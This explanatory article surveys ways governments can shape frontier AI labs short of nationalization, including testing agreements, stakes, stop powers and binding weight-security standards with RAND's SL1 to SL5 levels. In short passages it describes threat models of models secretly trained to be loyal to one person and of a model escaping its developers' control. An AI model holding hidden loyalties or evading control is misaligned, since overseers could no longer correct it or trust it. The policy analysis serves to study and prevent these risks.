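# State involvement in AI labs short of nationalization

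## What state involvement short of nationalization means

State involvement in AI labs short of nationalization covers the ways a government can shape what an AI company does while the company stays in private hands. A government may set security rules for the company, send officials to test its products, buy some of its shares, or order it to hold a product back. The US government did the last of these in 2026, although it owned no part of the company involved, Anthropic. It temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a model that Anthropic considered ready for the public, because officials believed they had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review's 2026 analysis *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the episode as evidence that the fight is now more about who decides when a model is safe enough to release than about who owns the lab.

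### Labs, weights and computing power

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Some are independent and others are divisions of much larger firms, which matters for any attempt to take one over.

To train a model, engineers run huge amounts of text and other data through a program that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good. The finished numbers, called the model weights, are stored as a computer file. Anyone who copies that file has the model, even if training it cost billions of dollars, which is why much of the argument about state involvement concerns theft.

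Training also takes very large numbers of specialized chips, housed in data centers that use a lot of electricity. Labs need the same chips afterwards to serve customers. A handful of cloud companies supply much of this computing power, and they have influence of their own. In the Fable 5 case, according to The Cairo Review, public reporting suggests that Amazon Web Services alerted US officials to the problem. A government can therefore gain leverage over a lab through its weights or chips as well as through its shares.

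### Ownership and control

Nationalization means that the state takes ownership and full control of a company or industry. The central legal step is the transfer of shares or assets to the state, through a statute or a purchase. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and the president can't seize an industry by decree alone. Harry Truman tried to take over the steel mills that way in 1952, and the Supreme Court stopped him because Congress hadn't authorized it. American takeovers have mostly been rescues. Conrail, which Congress created, took over bankrupt railroads in 1976, and the Treasury acquired a majority of General Motors in 2009. Both companies later returned to private investors.

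Ownership and control of a company usually go together, but a government can have one without much of the other. When the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were failing in 2008, a federal regulator took over the powers of their directors and shareholders, while private investors kept their shares. The government then controlled the companies while owning very little of them. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake (Kalash 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). If those shares carried no votes, they would entitle the government to part of the gains but give it no say in the company's decisions.

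The word "nationalization" is therefore too imprecise for judging a particular measure. The Cairo Review suggests asking instead who has custody of the model, who may authorize its release, who gets access to it, and who makes the final decision when company and government disagree. The answers can differ by subject. A government might have a veto over a lab's work on cyberweapons but no say in its consumer chatbot.

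### The measures in order of intrusiveness

The list below is ranked by how far each measure moves decisions from the company to the state, starting with the mildest. The ranking ignores money, so a shareholding without votes comes early.

1. Under a voluntary agreement, a lab promises to let a government body test its models, or to hire an outside auditor, and it can walk away.
2. With non-voting shares, or with warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price), the government takes part in a lab's gains and has no say in its decisions.
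3. Under a reporting duty, a lab must tell the government about large training runs, test results and accidents.
4. Under charity and corporate law, a state attorney general can hold a lab to the public purpose in its founding documents.
5. Under a licensed-audit system, a lab must submit to an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor with a government license.
6. Under a binding security standard, a lab must protect its weights against attackers of a stated strength.
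7. With conditional computing power, the government supplies or subsidizes chips, electricity or land and asks for commitments in return.
8. Embedded evaluators are government employees who work inside a lab, with standing access to its models, staff and records.
9. With an emergency order, the government suspends or restricts a model for a limited time.
10. Under a licensing system, a lab may not release an advanced model until the government approves it.
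11. A golden share gives the government a standing veto over listed decisions, whatever the share's money value.
12. With a voting majority or control of the board, the government can direct the company's strategy while some private investors remain.

Full nationalization is the next step in this order of intrusiveness. The order is rough, because a measure's terms can move it several places. For example, a golden share that only lets the state block a lab's sale to foreigners intrudes far less than a rule that every release needs a license.

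### Where the debate began

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In one essay, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, to follow soon after, and he thought no government would leave its development to a startup.

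His first reason was that a private company probably cannot protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service that makes stealing them its first priority. Adequate protection, he argued, would require strict staff vetting, guarded buildings and close help from American intelligence agencies. He also thought that a technology with such military importance belonged under a constitutional chain of command rather than under a chief executive's sole control. He argued that competing companies have commercial reasons to hurry past safety problems, while a merged project could use part of its lead to solve them. He considered regulation too slow for a period in which the facts might change every week.

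Aschenbrenner wrote that the project need not be "literal nationalization", though he is often cited as predicting it. He imagined a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government, which the labs would join more or less voluntarily. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The labs might remain privately owned, but they would no longer operate separately.

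Later in 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke replied that they expected the US government to use separate policy levers on labs that stayed private, rather than launch a new Manhattan Project. They thought it would add more levers as its worries about national security grew. They called this process soft nationalization and sorted thirteen sets of levers into four groups.

| Group | What the levers act on | A light form | A heavy form |
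|---|---|---|---|
| Management and governance | Oversight, leadership, joint projects with government | Monitoring of a lab's key figures | Merger of AI teams into a federal agency |
| Operational control | Development, customers, uses of models, computing power | Reports on large training runs | A ban on training above a set size |
| Security and containment | Staff, research secrets, cybersecurity, confinement of models | Reports on security incidents | State allocation of key researchers, in effect conscription |
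| Financial ownership and control | Shares, profits, taxes | A minority stake of 10 to 25 percent | A complete buyout |

Cheng and Katzke gave three reasons for thinking a full takeover unlikely. First, American policymakers tend to believe that private competition produced the country's lead in AI, and a takeover would remove the competitors and the incentives. Second, the practical obstacles are huge. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, their AI work was bound up with the rest of their business, and any seizure would set off a major legal and political fight. Third, the government could probably get what it wanted by less drastic means, through some combination of policy levers.

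The argument that obstacles would deter nationalization is the weakest of these, because a government that came to see superintelligence as a matter of national survival might well accept the lawsuits and pay the compensation. The argument that the government has easier means is stronger, because it applies even if the government becomes alarmed. If officials can already direct the uses of AI that bear on national security, ownership adds little. Cheng and Katzke also expected officials to take years to become as alarmed as many AI researchers, and to try many of the levers in the meantime. Whether the government went further would then depend on how well those levers worked. They did not rule out nationalization. In one of their scenarios, set in 2035, the government buys a biotechnology startup outright because its AI has made new bioweapons easy to design.

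When readers raised the point, they conceded that some of the levers are too mild to be called "soft nationalization." Government contracts and routine inspections are normal in many industries that nobody would call nationalized, even softly. The term fits an accumulation of measures better than any one of them.

Cheng and Katzke were making a forecast. They said explicitly that they did not advocate any of the levers, or even treating AI as a national security matter. Aschenbrenner also called his main claim descriptive, though he went on to defend the project as the only sane option. Readers can easily mistake a list of what governments may do for a recommendation.

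Events up to the end of 2026 look more like Cheng and Katzke's forecast, although Aschenbrenner's dates have not yet passed. The labs remain separate and private. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day process for labs to give the government access to new models before release, but did not require a license. The Cairo Review calls this state access without formal state control. It predicts that the government will next gain visibility into what labs are doing, then set conditions on what they may release, then absorb some of their work into defense and intelligence, with outright takeover as an option in a crisis.

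### The government's testing body

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Commerce Department, and is the AI industry's main point of contact with the federal government. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, often before release. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier partners. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had done more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can find out what a model can do without them. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

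That access is real, but the office that has it is unstable. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would put the office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the director resigned in July after three months in the post and that the head of NIST stepped in. By November the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story in ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The version in PBS News, *AP sources* (2026), reports that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An evaluator in that position may know a lot about a model and still find it hard to publish an unwelcome result.

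Recent documents call the center CAISSI, for Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the older name, CAISI, remains common. The federal government now uses "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the change more aspirational than accurate.

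### Positions and the state of the law

There are roughly four camps on how far the state should go. The first wants binding public rules. "No industry gets to police itself," said Representative Sara Jacobs in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). California already has a frontier AI law, SB 53, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect in *Trust but Verify* that its application will matter well beyond the state. The second camp is more concerned with who gets the profits. Kalash would have governments hold small, non-voting stakes through a separate public fund, in return for the computing power, energy and contracts that labs receive, but he warns that a state with money in a lab may hesitate to investigate it. The third camp opposes state control and would leave the companies alone. President Trump has leaned this way,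 speaking of "tremendous self-regulation" alongside existing law enforcement, as IANS reported in *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), although his administration restricted Fable 5. The fourth camp wants full public ownership. A US commission on economic and security relations with China went part of the way by formally calling for a "Manhattan Project for AGI", which *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites among the growing demands for deeper government involvement.

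In December 2026, the main federal arrangement is a voluntary accord from September, whose six signatories have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Members of Congress have proposed three serious bills, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. All three would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Congress has passed none of them, and the United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety.

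## Deciding what state control would have to achieve

A test for partial measures can come from the debate over a far more drastic one, a single state-run project that would replace the separate frontier labs. Supporters of such a project have described what state control is for, and critics have described what could go wrong. Both lists deserve some suspicion. Adam Thierer writes in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. The calls may be right about AI, but a government that acts on them should be able to show a result afterwards.

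Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, ranked three ways of building advanced AI: private companies, a national project, and a partnership of the US, its allies and the companies. The national project came first on security against theft but last on avoiding a race with rivals, keeping the peace, and resisting misuse by whoever runs it. Private companies came last on security, safety and legitimacy.

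In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared an American national project with light regulation like today's. They rated the risk that terrorists or other malicious actors misuse AI as high under light regulation and low under a national project. They rated the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime as medium under light regulation and high under a national project. The risk that humans lose control of AI was high in both cases, because they expect a national project to rush. These ratings are judgments, but both papers suggest that a state project would be good at keeping AI away from outsiders but bad at restraining the people who work inside it.

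### Five benefits a state project is supposed to bring

The most obvious claimed benefit is protecting model weights from foreign states. A single project would have fewer systems to defend than several labs and could draw on the government's security services. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts this but gives reasons why the gain might be small. A single project would be a more valuable target, so China might attack it harder and earlier, before the defenses were ready. A larger project also has more of some weak points, such as staff and buildings. The government could also provide strong security to several labs, or require it of them. Forethought guesses that centralizing would do more to keep weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive.

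RAND, an American research institute, grades lab security from SL1 to SL5 by how strong an attacker the lab can stop from stealing its model weights. Resisting a foreign state takes SL4 or SL5, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached SL3. A measure would have worked if a team with the skills of a foreign intelligence service staged a theft of the weights at each lab and failed every time.

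Officials also need to know what happens inside labs, because some dangers arise long before a model is released. Someone can steal or misuse a model used only in-house, and a powerful enough model might escape its developers' control during training. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) works out what a centralized project would need, without taking a position on whether the US should centralize. The project's technical teams would report on a fixed schedule, whenever the computing power behind a model had grown by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list.

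Companies had similar triggers in 2025, but with different thresholds. OpenAI's policy called for new tests each time effective computing power (a measure that also counts better algorithms) doubled. Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one. A government that relied on those policies would have checked some labs less often than others.

Information about the labs also has to reach officials quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Officials know enough about the labs if they can name each lab's most capable model, released or not, and if a serious finding takes only hours to reach someone with the power to act on it.

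The third claimed benefit is the authority to stop a dangerous model. The government restricted a model in the Fable 5 case, but The Cairo Review concludes that cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials apparently improvised the decision. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes settling the procedure in advance by having Congress create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or forbid larger training runs. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run briefly, and longer pauses would need more senior approval. A government has this authority when a statute specifies who may order a stop and on what evidence, and when each lab has shown in a drill that it can comply on time.

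Ending the race between domestic labs is the benefit most closely tied to having a single project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that building AGI without regard for its safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A careful lab therefore risks falling behind a careless one. When Hastings-Woodhouse was writing, Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single project would have no domestic rival, so it could set one list of danger thresholds and keep to it. Barnett and Scher add that a halt might be simpler to arrange with fewer developers to coordinate.

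Forethought points out that rivalry also gives labs reasons to scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research, and sell safer products where customers can tell the difference. Teams inside a single project might also race one another. The labs' safety work is therefore a better measure of racing than the number of labs. If racing has stopped, a lab doesn't cut its testing time when a competitor launches a stronger model, and it can hold a model back without falling behind.

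The fifth benefit is public legitimacy. Belfield considers a process legitimate if people widely accept it as fair and it spreads the benefits of AI broadly. A company has trouble meeting that standard once its decisions affect everyone. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national labs under democratic control if they fail in the financial markets.

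Belfield notes that a national project has its own legitimacy problem, because one country would be making decisions for all of humanity. Public ownership does not guarantee consent at home either, since officials can run a state lab without explaining themselves to anyone. An arrangement would be better evidence of consent if the legislature voted for it, its managers published reasons for their decisions, and it survived a change of the party in power.

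### Five dangers it might bring instead

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why AI makes concentration of power a more serious worry than earlier technologies did. Even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants to carry out orders, and their reluctance has limited what leaders can do. Sufficiently advanced AI could do that work and obey one person. The head of an AI project could also have models trained to be secretly loyal, and those models would then build the same loyalty into their successors.

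All this requires AI much more capable than the systems of 2025. It could happen in a country with several labs, but a single project makes it more likely. If only one developer were at the frontier, nobody outside it would have the skill to find a hidden loyalty or a comparable system to counter a compromised one. The government and the military would depend on one supplier for all their AI.

A single project could have checks and balances written into its rules. Forethought objects that these checks would be policies, which are easier to reverse than the commercial pressure that makes competing labs share access to their models. Spreading control among countries doesn't remove the problem either, because a global project could become powerful relative to any single member state, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Power remains dispersed if the government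 and military buy critical AI systems from at least two independent developers, and if no executive or official can use the strongest models alone and unmonitored.

Political misuse can happen without any state ownership. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. The company had refused to lift its bans on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In August a federal judge in California found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might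 alter its model to prevent its use in national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Although the legal rules differed, the judges were considering the same dispute, and they still disagreed about whether the government had acted out of caution or spite. Cases like this will keep arising if officials have wide discretion. A measure guards against misuse if it requires officials to give written reasons, lets a court review those reasons quickly, and treats labs that criticize the government the same as labs that don't.

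A more ordinary danger is that state control could drive away talent and reduce competition. Forethought expects a single project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive, with less reason to sell good systems soon and cheaply. China's government has far more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones, but the Cairo Review argues that a nationalized Chinese lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. Beijing therefore has good reason to steer its labs without taking them over.

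Competition also helps a government as a customer. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that a government with only one capable AI vendor has no leverage, and would have no capability if it excluded that vendor. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic partly because other labs had models to offer. A government could tell whether a measure is doing damage by tracking how many senior researchers leave after it takes effect and how many independent labs stay within a few months of the best model.

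Secrecy is harder to judge, because security requires some of it. A guarded site that keeps out spies also keeps out journalists and most scientists. Keeping labs private wouldn't solve this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing is also likely to promote secrecy and make public debate about the risks harder. Forethought's paper on coups recommends sharing whatever can't be public with several trusted groups, including many of the lab's employees, legislators from all major parties and independent auditors.

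Staff also need a safe way to object. Some federal agencies have formal channels for dissent, but Hastings-Woodhouse reports that it is still unclear whether whistleblower law protects the people who use them. Secrecy is acceptable if legislators of both parties and an independent auditor can read a lab's full risk reports, the public can read redacted versions, and employees can raise concerns without losing their jobs.

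The last danger is that a state project provokes rival states. Barnett and Scher think that other countries would see it as a Manhattan Project for AI, and that China might join the arms race or threaten sabotage. Forethought also sees a possible benefit, since pooling the West's chips in a single project could lengthen the American lead and let the US slow down when caution matters most. But China might centralize in response, try harder to steal the weights, or blockade Taiwan, where the most advanced chips come from. Leaders who had justified the project as a race against China would also find it politically hard to pause.

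Milder measures also carry some of this danger. The Cairo Review warns that Beijing may read every tie between an American lab and the government as evidence of containment. Any sign that a measure has avoided this reaction is weak, because a foreign government's motives are hard to observe. The best available sign is that Chinese officials keep talking to American officials about AI risks after the measure takes effect, and don't cite it as a reason to take over their own labs.

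### What ownership adds

A state-run project combines three things that a government could have separately. The state owns the lab, it has authority over what the lab does, and there is no other lab.

A state can use legal authority to protect model weights, see what a lab is doing and stop a model. A law can require a private company to meet a security standard, admit inspectors and obey a stop order. American regulators already have this kind of authority over commercial nuclear plants. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a plant needs emergency plans before it can get a license to operate.

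Ownership might let the government act faster, because an owner can give instructions that no statute provides for, while a private company can challenge the government in court. Aschenbrenner's complaint that regulation is too slow has some merit here. But the government would need a controlling share to gain that speed, and a well-drafted emergency power would provide much of it.

Ending domestic racing is different, because nationalization would do it by leaving only one project. Suppose the government buys a stake in one lab and persuades it to delay a model for three months of extra testing. The other labs carry on, and customers and researchers drift towards them, so the delay hurts the careful lab and does little for anyone's safety. A contract or veto that covers a single company has the same weakness. Partial measures can reduce racing only through rules that bind every lab, so that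 none gains by ignoring them. Forethought gives the example of a central body whose approval any lab would need before training a significantly more capable model. Neither such rules nor an American state project would slow Chinese labs.

Legitimacy depends on procedure, so neither state ownership nor a merger of the labs provides it. Concentration of power and loss of competition come mainly from having a single project, and a country with several regulated labs avoids the worst of both. Political misuse comes from state authority itself, so it remains a danger under partial measures. The danger grows if the government adds more of these measures without limits on its discretion.

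Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralizing would do more harm than good. It thinks regulation could handle most of the bad effects of domestic racing and that the government could secure several labs, so centralizing would bring few benefits to offset the concentration of power. The conclusion might change if either assumption failed, or for someone more worried about AI that humans can't control. Forethought puts the chance of doom from that source below 10 percent, whereas Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome if superintelligence comes soon. Yet they also reject a national project, and want governments to build the means to halt frontier development worldwide.

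Forethought also argues that the choice between a single project and a set of regulated labs matters less than doing either one well. Both need a competent government. It would be a mistake to compare an ideal state project with labs under weak rules, or ideal rules with a badly run state project.

### A scorecard for any measure

| Test | Question | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Can every lab keep its weights from a foreign state? | |
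| Sight | Do officials learn of dangerous abilities in time to act? | |
| Stopping | Can a named authority lawfully halt a model? | |
| Racing | Can a lab take time over safety without losing its place? | |
| Legitimacy | Does the arrangement have public consent and give public reasons? | |
| Concentration | Do several independent developers remain, with no one in sole control? | |
| Political misuse | Are critics of the government safe from retaliation? | |
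| Talent and competition | Do researchers stay and rival labs keep up? | |
| Secrecy | Can legislators, auditors and the public see enough to object? | |
| Provocation | Do rival states keep talking rather than escalate? | |

Each measure gets a separate score for each of the five benefits, from weights to legitimacy. It passes if it produces the sign described above at every frontier lab, someone independent can check this, and neither a lab nor a single official can cancel the measure alone. It scores partial if the sign appears but one of these conditions is missing, and it fails if the sign doesn't appear. A voluntary agreement can score no better than partial, because a lab can cancel it alone.

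A measure gets a mark for each of the five dangers, based on how great the danger is with and without the measure. The mark is a pass if the danger is no greater with the measure, partial if the danger grows but a court, legislature or auditor can enforce a safeguard against it, and a fail if it grows without such a safeguard. The marks depend on the terms as written, since officials and owners change. Adding them up would be misleading, because four passes elsewhere can't make up for a concentration of power that nobody can reverse.

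## Setting binding security standards for AI labs

A binding security standard legally requires every frontier lab to protect its model weights against attackers of a specified strength, and penalizes labs that fall short. Each lab stays private and pays for its own guards, buildings and networks. Keeping weights from foreign states is the most obvious benefit that supporters claim for a state project, so a standard that achieved this would remove one of the best arguments for a takeover.

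The labs now hold secrets that a government would normally classify. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency agreed, but confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

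A foreign intelligence service could copy one of the unreleased models and use it to find the weaknesses again, or it could take the researchers' notes on them and skip that work. The notes are much easier to transfer, and most AI security standards do less to protect them than to protect the models.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND set out its scale of security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level includes everything the lower levels require. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could manage each one.

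| Level | Attacker the lab can probably stop | Some of what the level demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Commercial security products, access controls, a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive activity, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and the lab's own staff | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
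| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, integrity tests for staff, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

The specialists mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on basic points about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. RAND describes its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a statute that simply ordered labs to "reach SL4" would leave the regulator and the labs to argue about what that means.

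The labs don't publish a security rating, so it is hard to say where they stand in 2026. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, could offer only a personal estimate. Belfield judged in 2024 that no company had reached SL3, though some labs have tightened their security since. Mitch, Malone and colleagues report in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025) that Google did so after finding that a Gemini model was close to being able to help with damaging cyberattacks. But CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, wrote in 2025 that the Chinese state could still steal the most advanced American models. No public evidence shows that any lab has since reached SL4, and the people working on SL5 do not expect labs to have it before 2028.

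### What the work on SL5 has produced

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, has worked on the problem since March 2025. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the group's first draft. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

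The draft starts from a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it are smaller "weight enclaves", which contain the models and every machine that has to read their weights. Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run in an enclave, so researchers must run experiments elsewhere on the isolated network. Hardware caps how much data can leave an enclave, so a thief who defeats every other defense still can't get the weights out quickly.

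The buildings follow the rules American intelligence agencies use for rooms where they handle classified material. The walls block stray radio signals, which can reveal what a computer is doing, and wireless devices are banned inside. Two people with the highest level of vetting must be present at all times.

This design suits a lab that uses its best model mainly for its own AI research, which the task force expects to become the more valuable use, but not a lab that wants to sell it to millions of people over the internet. A law that required the draft's version of SL5 today would therefore keep the best models off the market, and it would also be expensive.

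Some problems remain unsolved even for a lab that accepts the isolation. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for some of their protection, and chipmakers do not design their chips to resist an attacker with physical access. Nobody can reliably detect poisoned training data. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites from a top foreign intelligence service, and whether private companies can vet their own staff well enough.

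The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, and hopes to have this option ready by 2028 or 2029. Secure buildings and new chips take years to develop, so a government that waits for an alarming model before it legislates will be too late to secure that model. IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed a national sprint towards SL5 to try to shorten the development time.

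### What a limit on outgoing data can do

Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for the cap on outgoing data and leave each lab to choose its own. How long a thief would need to steal a model depends on that choice. The time in days equals the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the model) times the bytes each one occupies, divided by the daily limit.

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, for a total of 1,000 gigabytes. With a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, a thief who used the entire allowance would need 1,000 days to copy it out, by which time the model would be badly out of date. A limit of 100 gigabytes a day would cut that to 10 days.

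A thief could take the model faster than those figures suggest. Storing each parameter in half a byte would lower the model's quality somewhat but cut the 1,000 days to 500. If the lab kept copies in ten enclaves, each with its own 1-gigabyte allowance, a thief inside all of them could take a different tenth from each and finish in 100 days. A rule should therefore set one limit for all copies of a model together. The cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the model out on a disk. The draft requires labs to move larger amounts of data on encrypted drives, so controls on the people who handle those drives matter as much as the cap.

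The limit has to allow legitimate work. Models produce text in tokens, pieces of words that take up about four bytes each, so 1 gigabyte a day allows roughly 250 million tokens, or about 190 million words. That is plenty for people to read, though automated research could need more. But a public service that sent 1,000 tokens a day to each of 100 million customers would need a limit of 400 gigabytes a day, at which a thief could remove the whole terabyte in two and a half days.

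RAND's specialists argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and almost painless, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to normal use. Based on the arithmetic, the first group seems right about a model used only inside the lab, and the second about a model offered to the public.

A cap does not protect research ideas. At a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, or about 12 kilobytes a second, a 30-kilobyte description of a new training method would get through in under three seconds. A researcher could also just remember it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways for such ideas to leak. The specialists consulted for the paper thought that even weak attackers could often succeed through people, for instance when an employee says too much at a conference.

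Labs' research ideas are worth stealing because better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The main defense is to divide the work so that few people know all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a separate five-level scale for protecting these ideas. They expect this to reduce productivity more than protecting model weights would, because the ideas are spread through everyone's daily work. The scale's first two levels are ordinary good practice, but the top two could restrict researchers' travel and conversations.

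### What older security rules teach

American law already makes private companies guard dangerous or sensitive things. Mitch and colleagues compared the rules for chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services and defense contractors. They count seven regimes, but their list has eight. They also conducted 17 interviews in early 2025, few of them with current employees of AI labs. Companies publish little about their security, so the study could not determine which regime prevents the most breaches, and its findings are mainly about whether companies follow the rules.

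They concluded that a regime needs a capable body to run it, clear requirements, independent checks and real penalties. Where one of these was weak, more companies left gaps in their security.

Such rules can fail when companies comply only on paper. The Defense Department used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of contractors and found that some had not set up a second proof of identity at login. The department now requires many contractors to get an outside assessment. Outside checks can fail too. Researchers who tested the scanning tools behind payment-card certificates found that some tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses could still pass. In health care, the number of federal investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while breaches rose sharply.

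Rules also go out of date. The Department of Homeland Security went more than ten years without reviewing its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants. The legal authority for the whole program expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce its rules. Ten years is far too long to go without reviewing AI rules, and a law with an expiry date needs a plan for what happens if Congress doesn't renew it.

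Strict rules also favor large companies. Many firms with fewer than 50 employees told researchers and officials that security requirements kept them out of defense work. The same would probably happen in AI, because a shielded building costs about as much for a small lab as for a large one. Exempting small labs would be a poor solution, since a powerful model is just as useful to a thief whoever made it. Shared secure data centers or public subsidies would help smaller labs without lowering the standard.

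### The choices in drafting a standard

The drafter must first decide what the standard protects. RAND concentrated on weights because a lab can keep them in a few places, whereas many people need to know how a model works. A rule for weights must also cover the chips that process them and the staff who can reach them, since a thief could get the weights through either. Research ideas need a different rule. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a lab might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its ideas. A sensible law would do the same and add much stricter handling for a short list of exceptional secrets, such as the methods behind the cryptography discoveries.

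The next choice is who writes the rule. On September 16, 2026, a coalition of 20 organizations and five individuals demanded that the government, rather than AI companies, set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. The coalition, which included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, made the demand in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). It also called for compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further than Congress. It argued that that summer's incidents with AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers had shown the limits of voluntary transparency.

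The letter is about safety in general, not theft specifically, but its argument applies well to protecting model weights. Much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people outside the lab, so the lab has too little reason to pay for protection. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, relies on audits and sets no binding federal safety standards.

If government officials write the standards, they may be slow and know less than the labs. The electricity industry uses a compromise in which its own body drafts the security standards and a federal regulator approves and enforces them. Even so, a government review found that the grid's standards left out some recommended cybersecurity practices. For AI, Congress could specify in the statute which attackers labs must be able to stop, and leave the technical details to NIST, which can revise them faster than Congress could.

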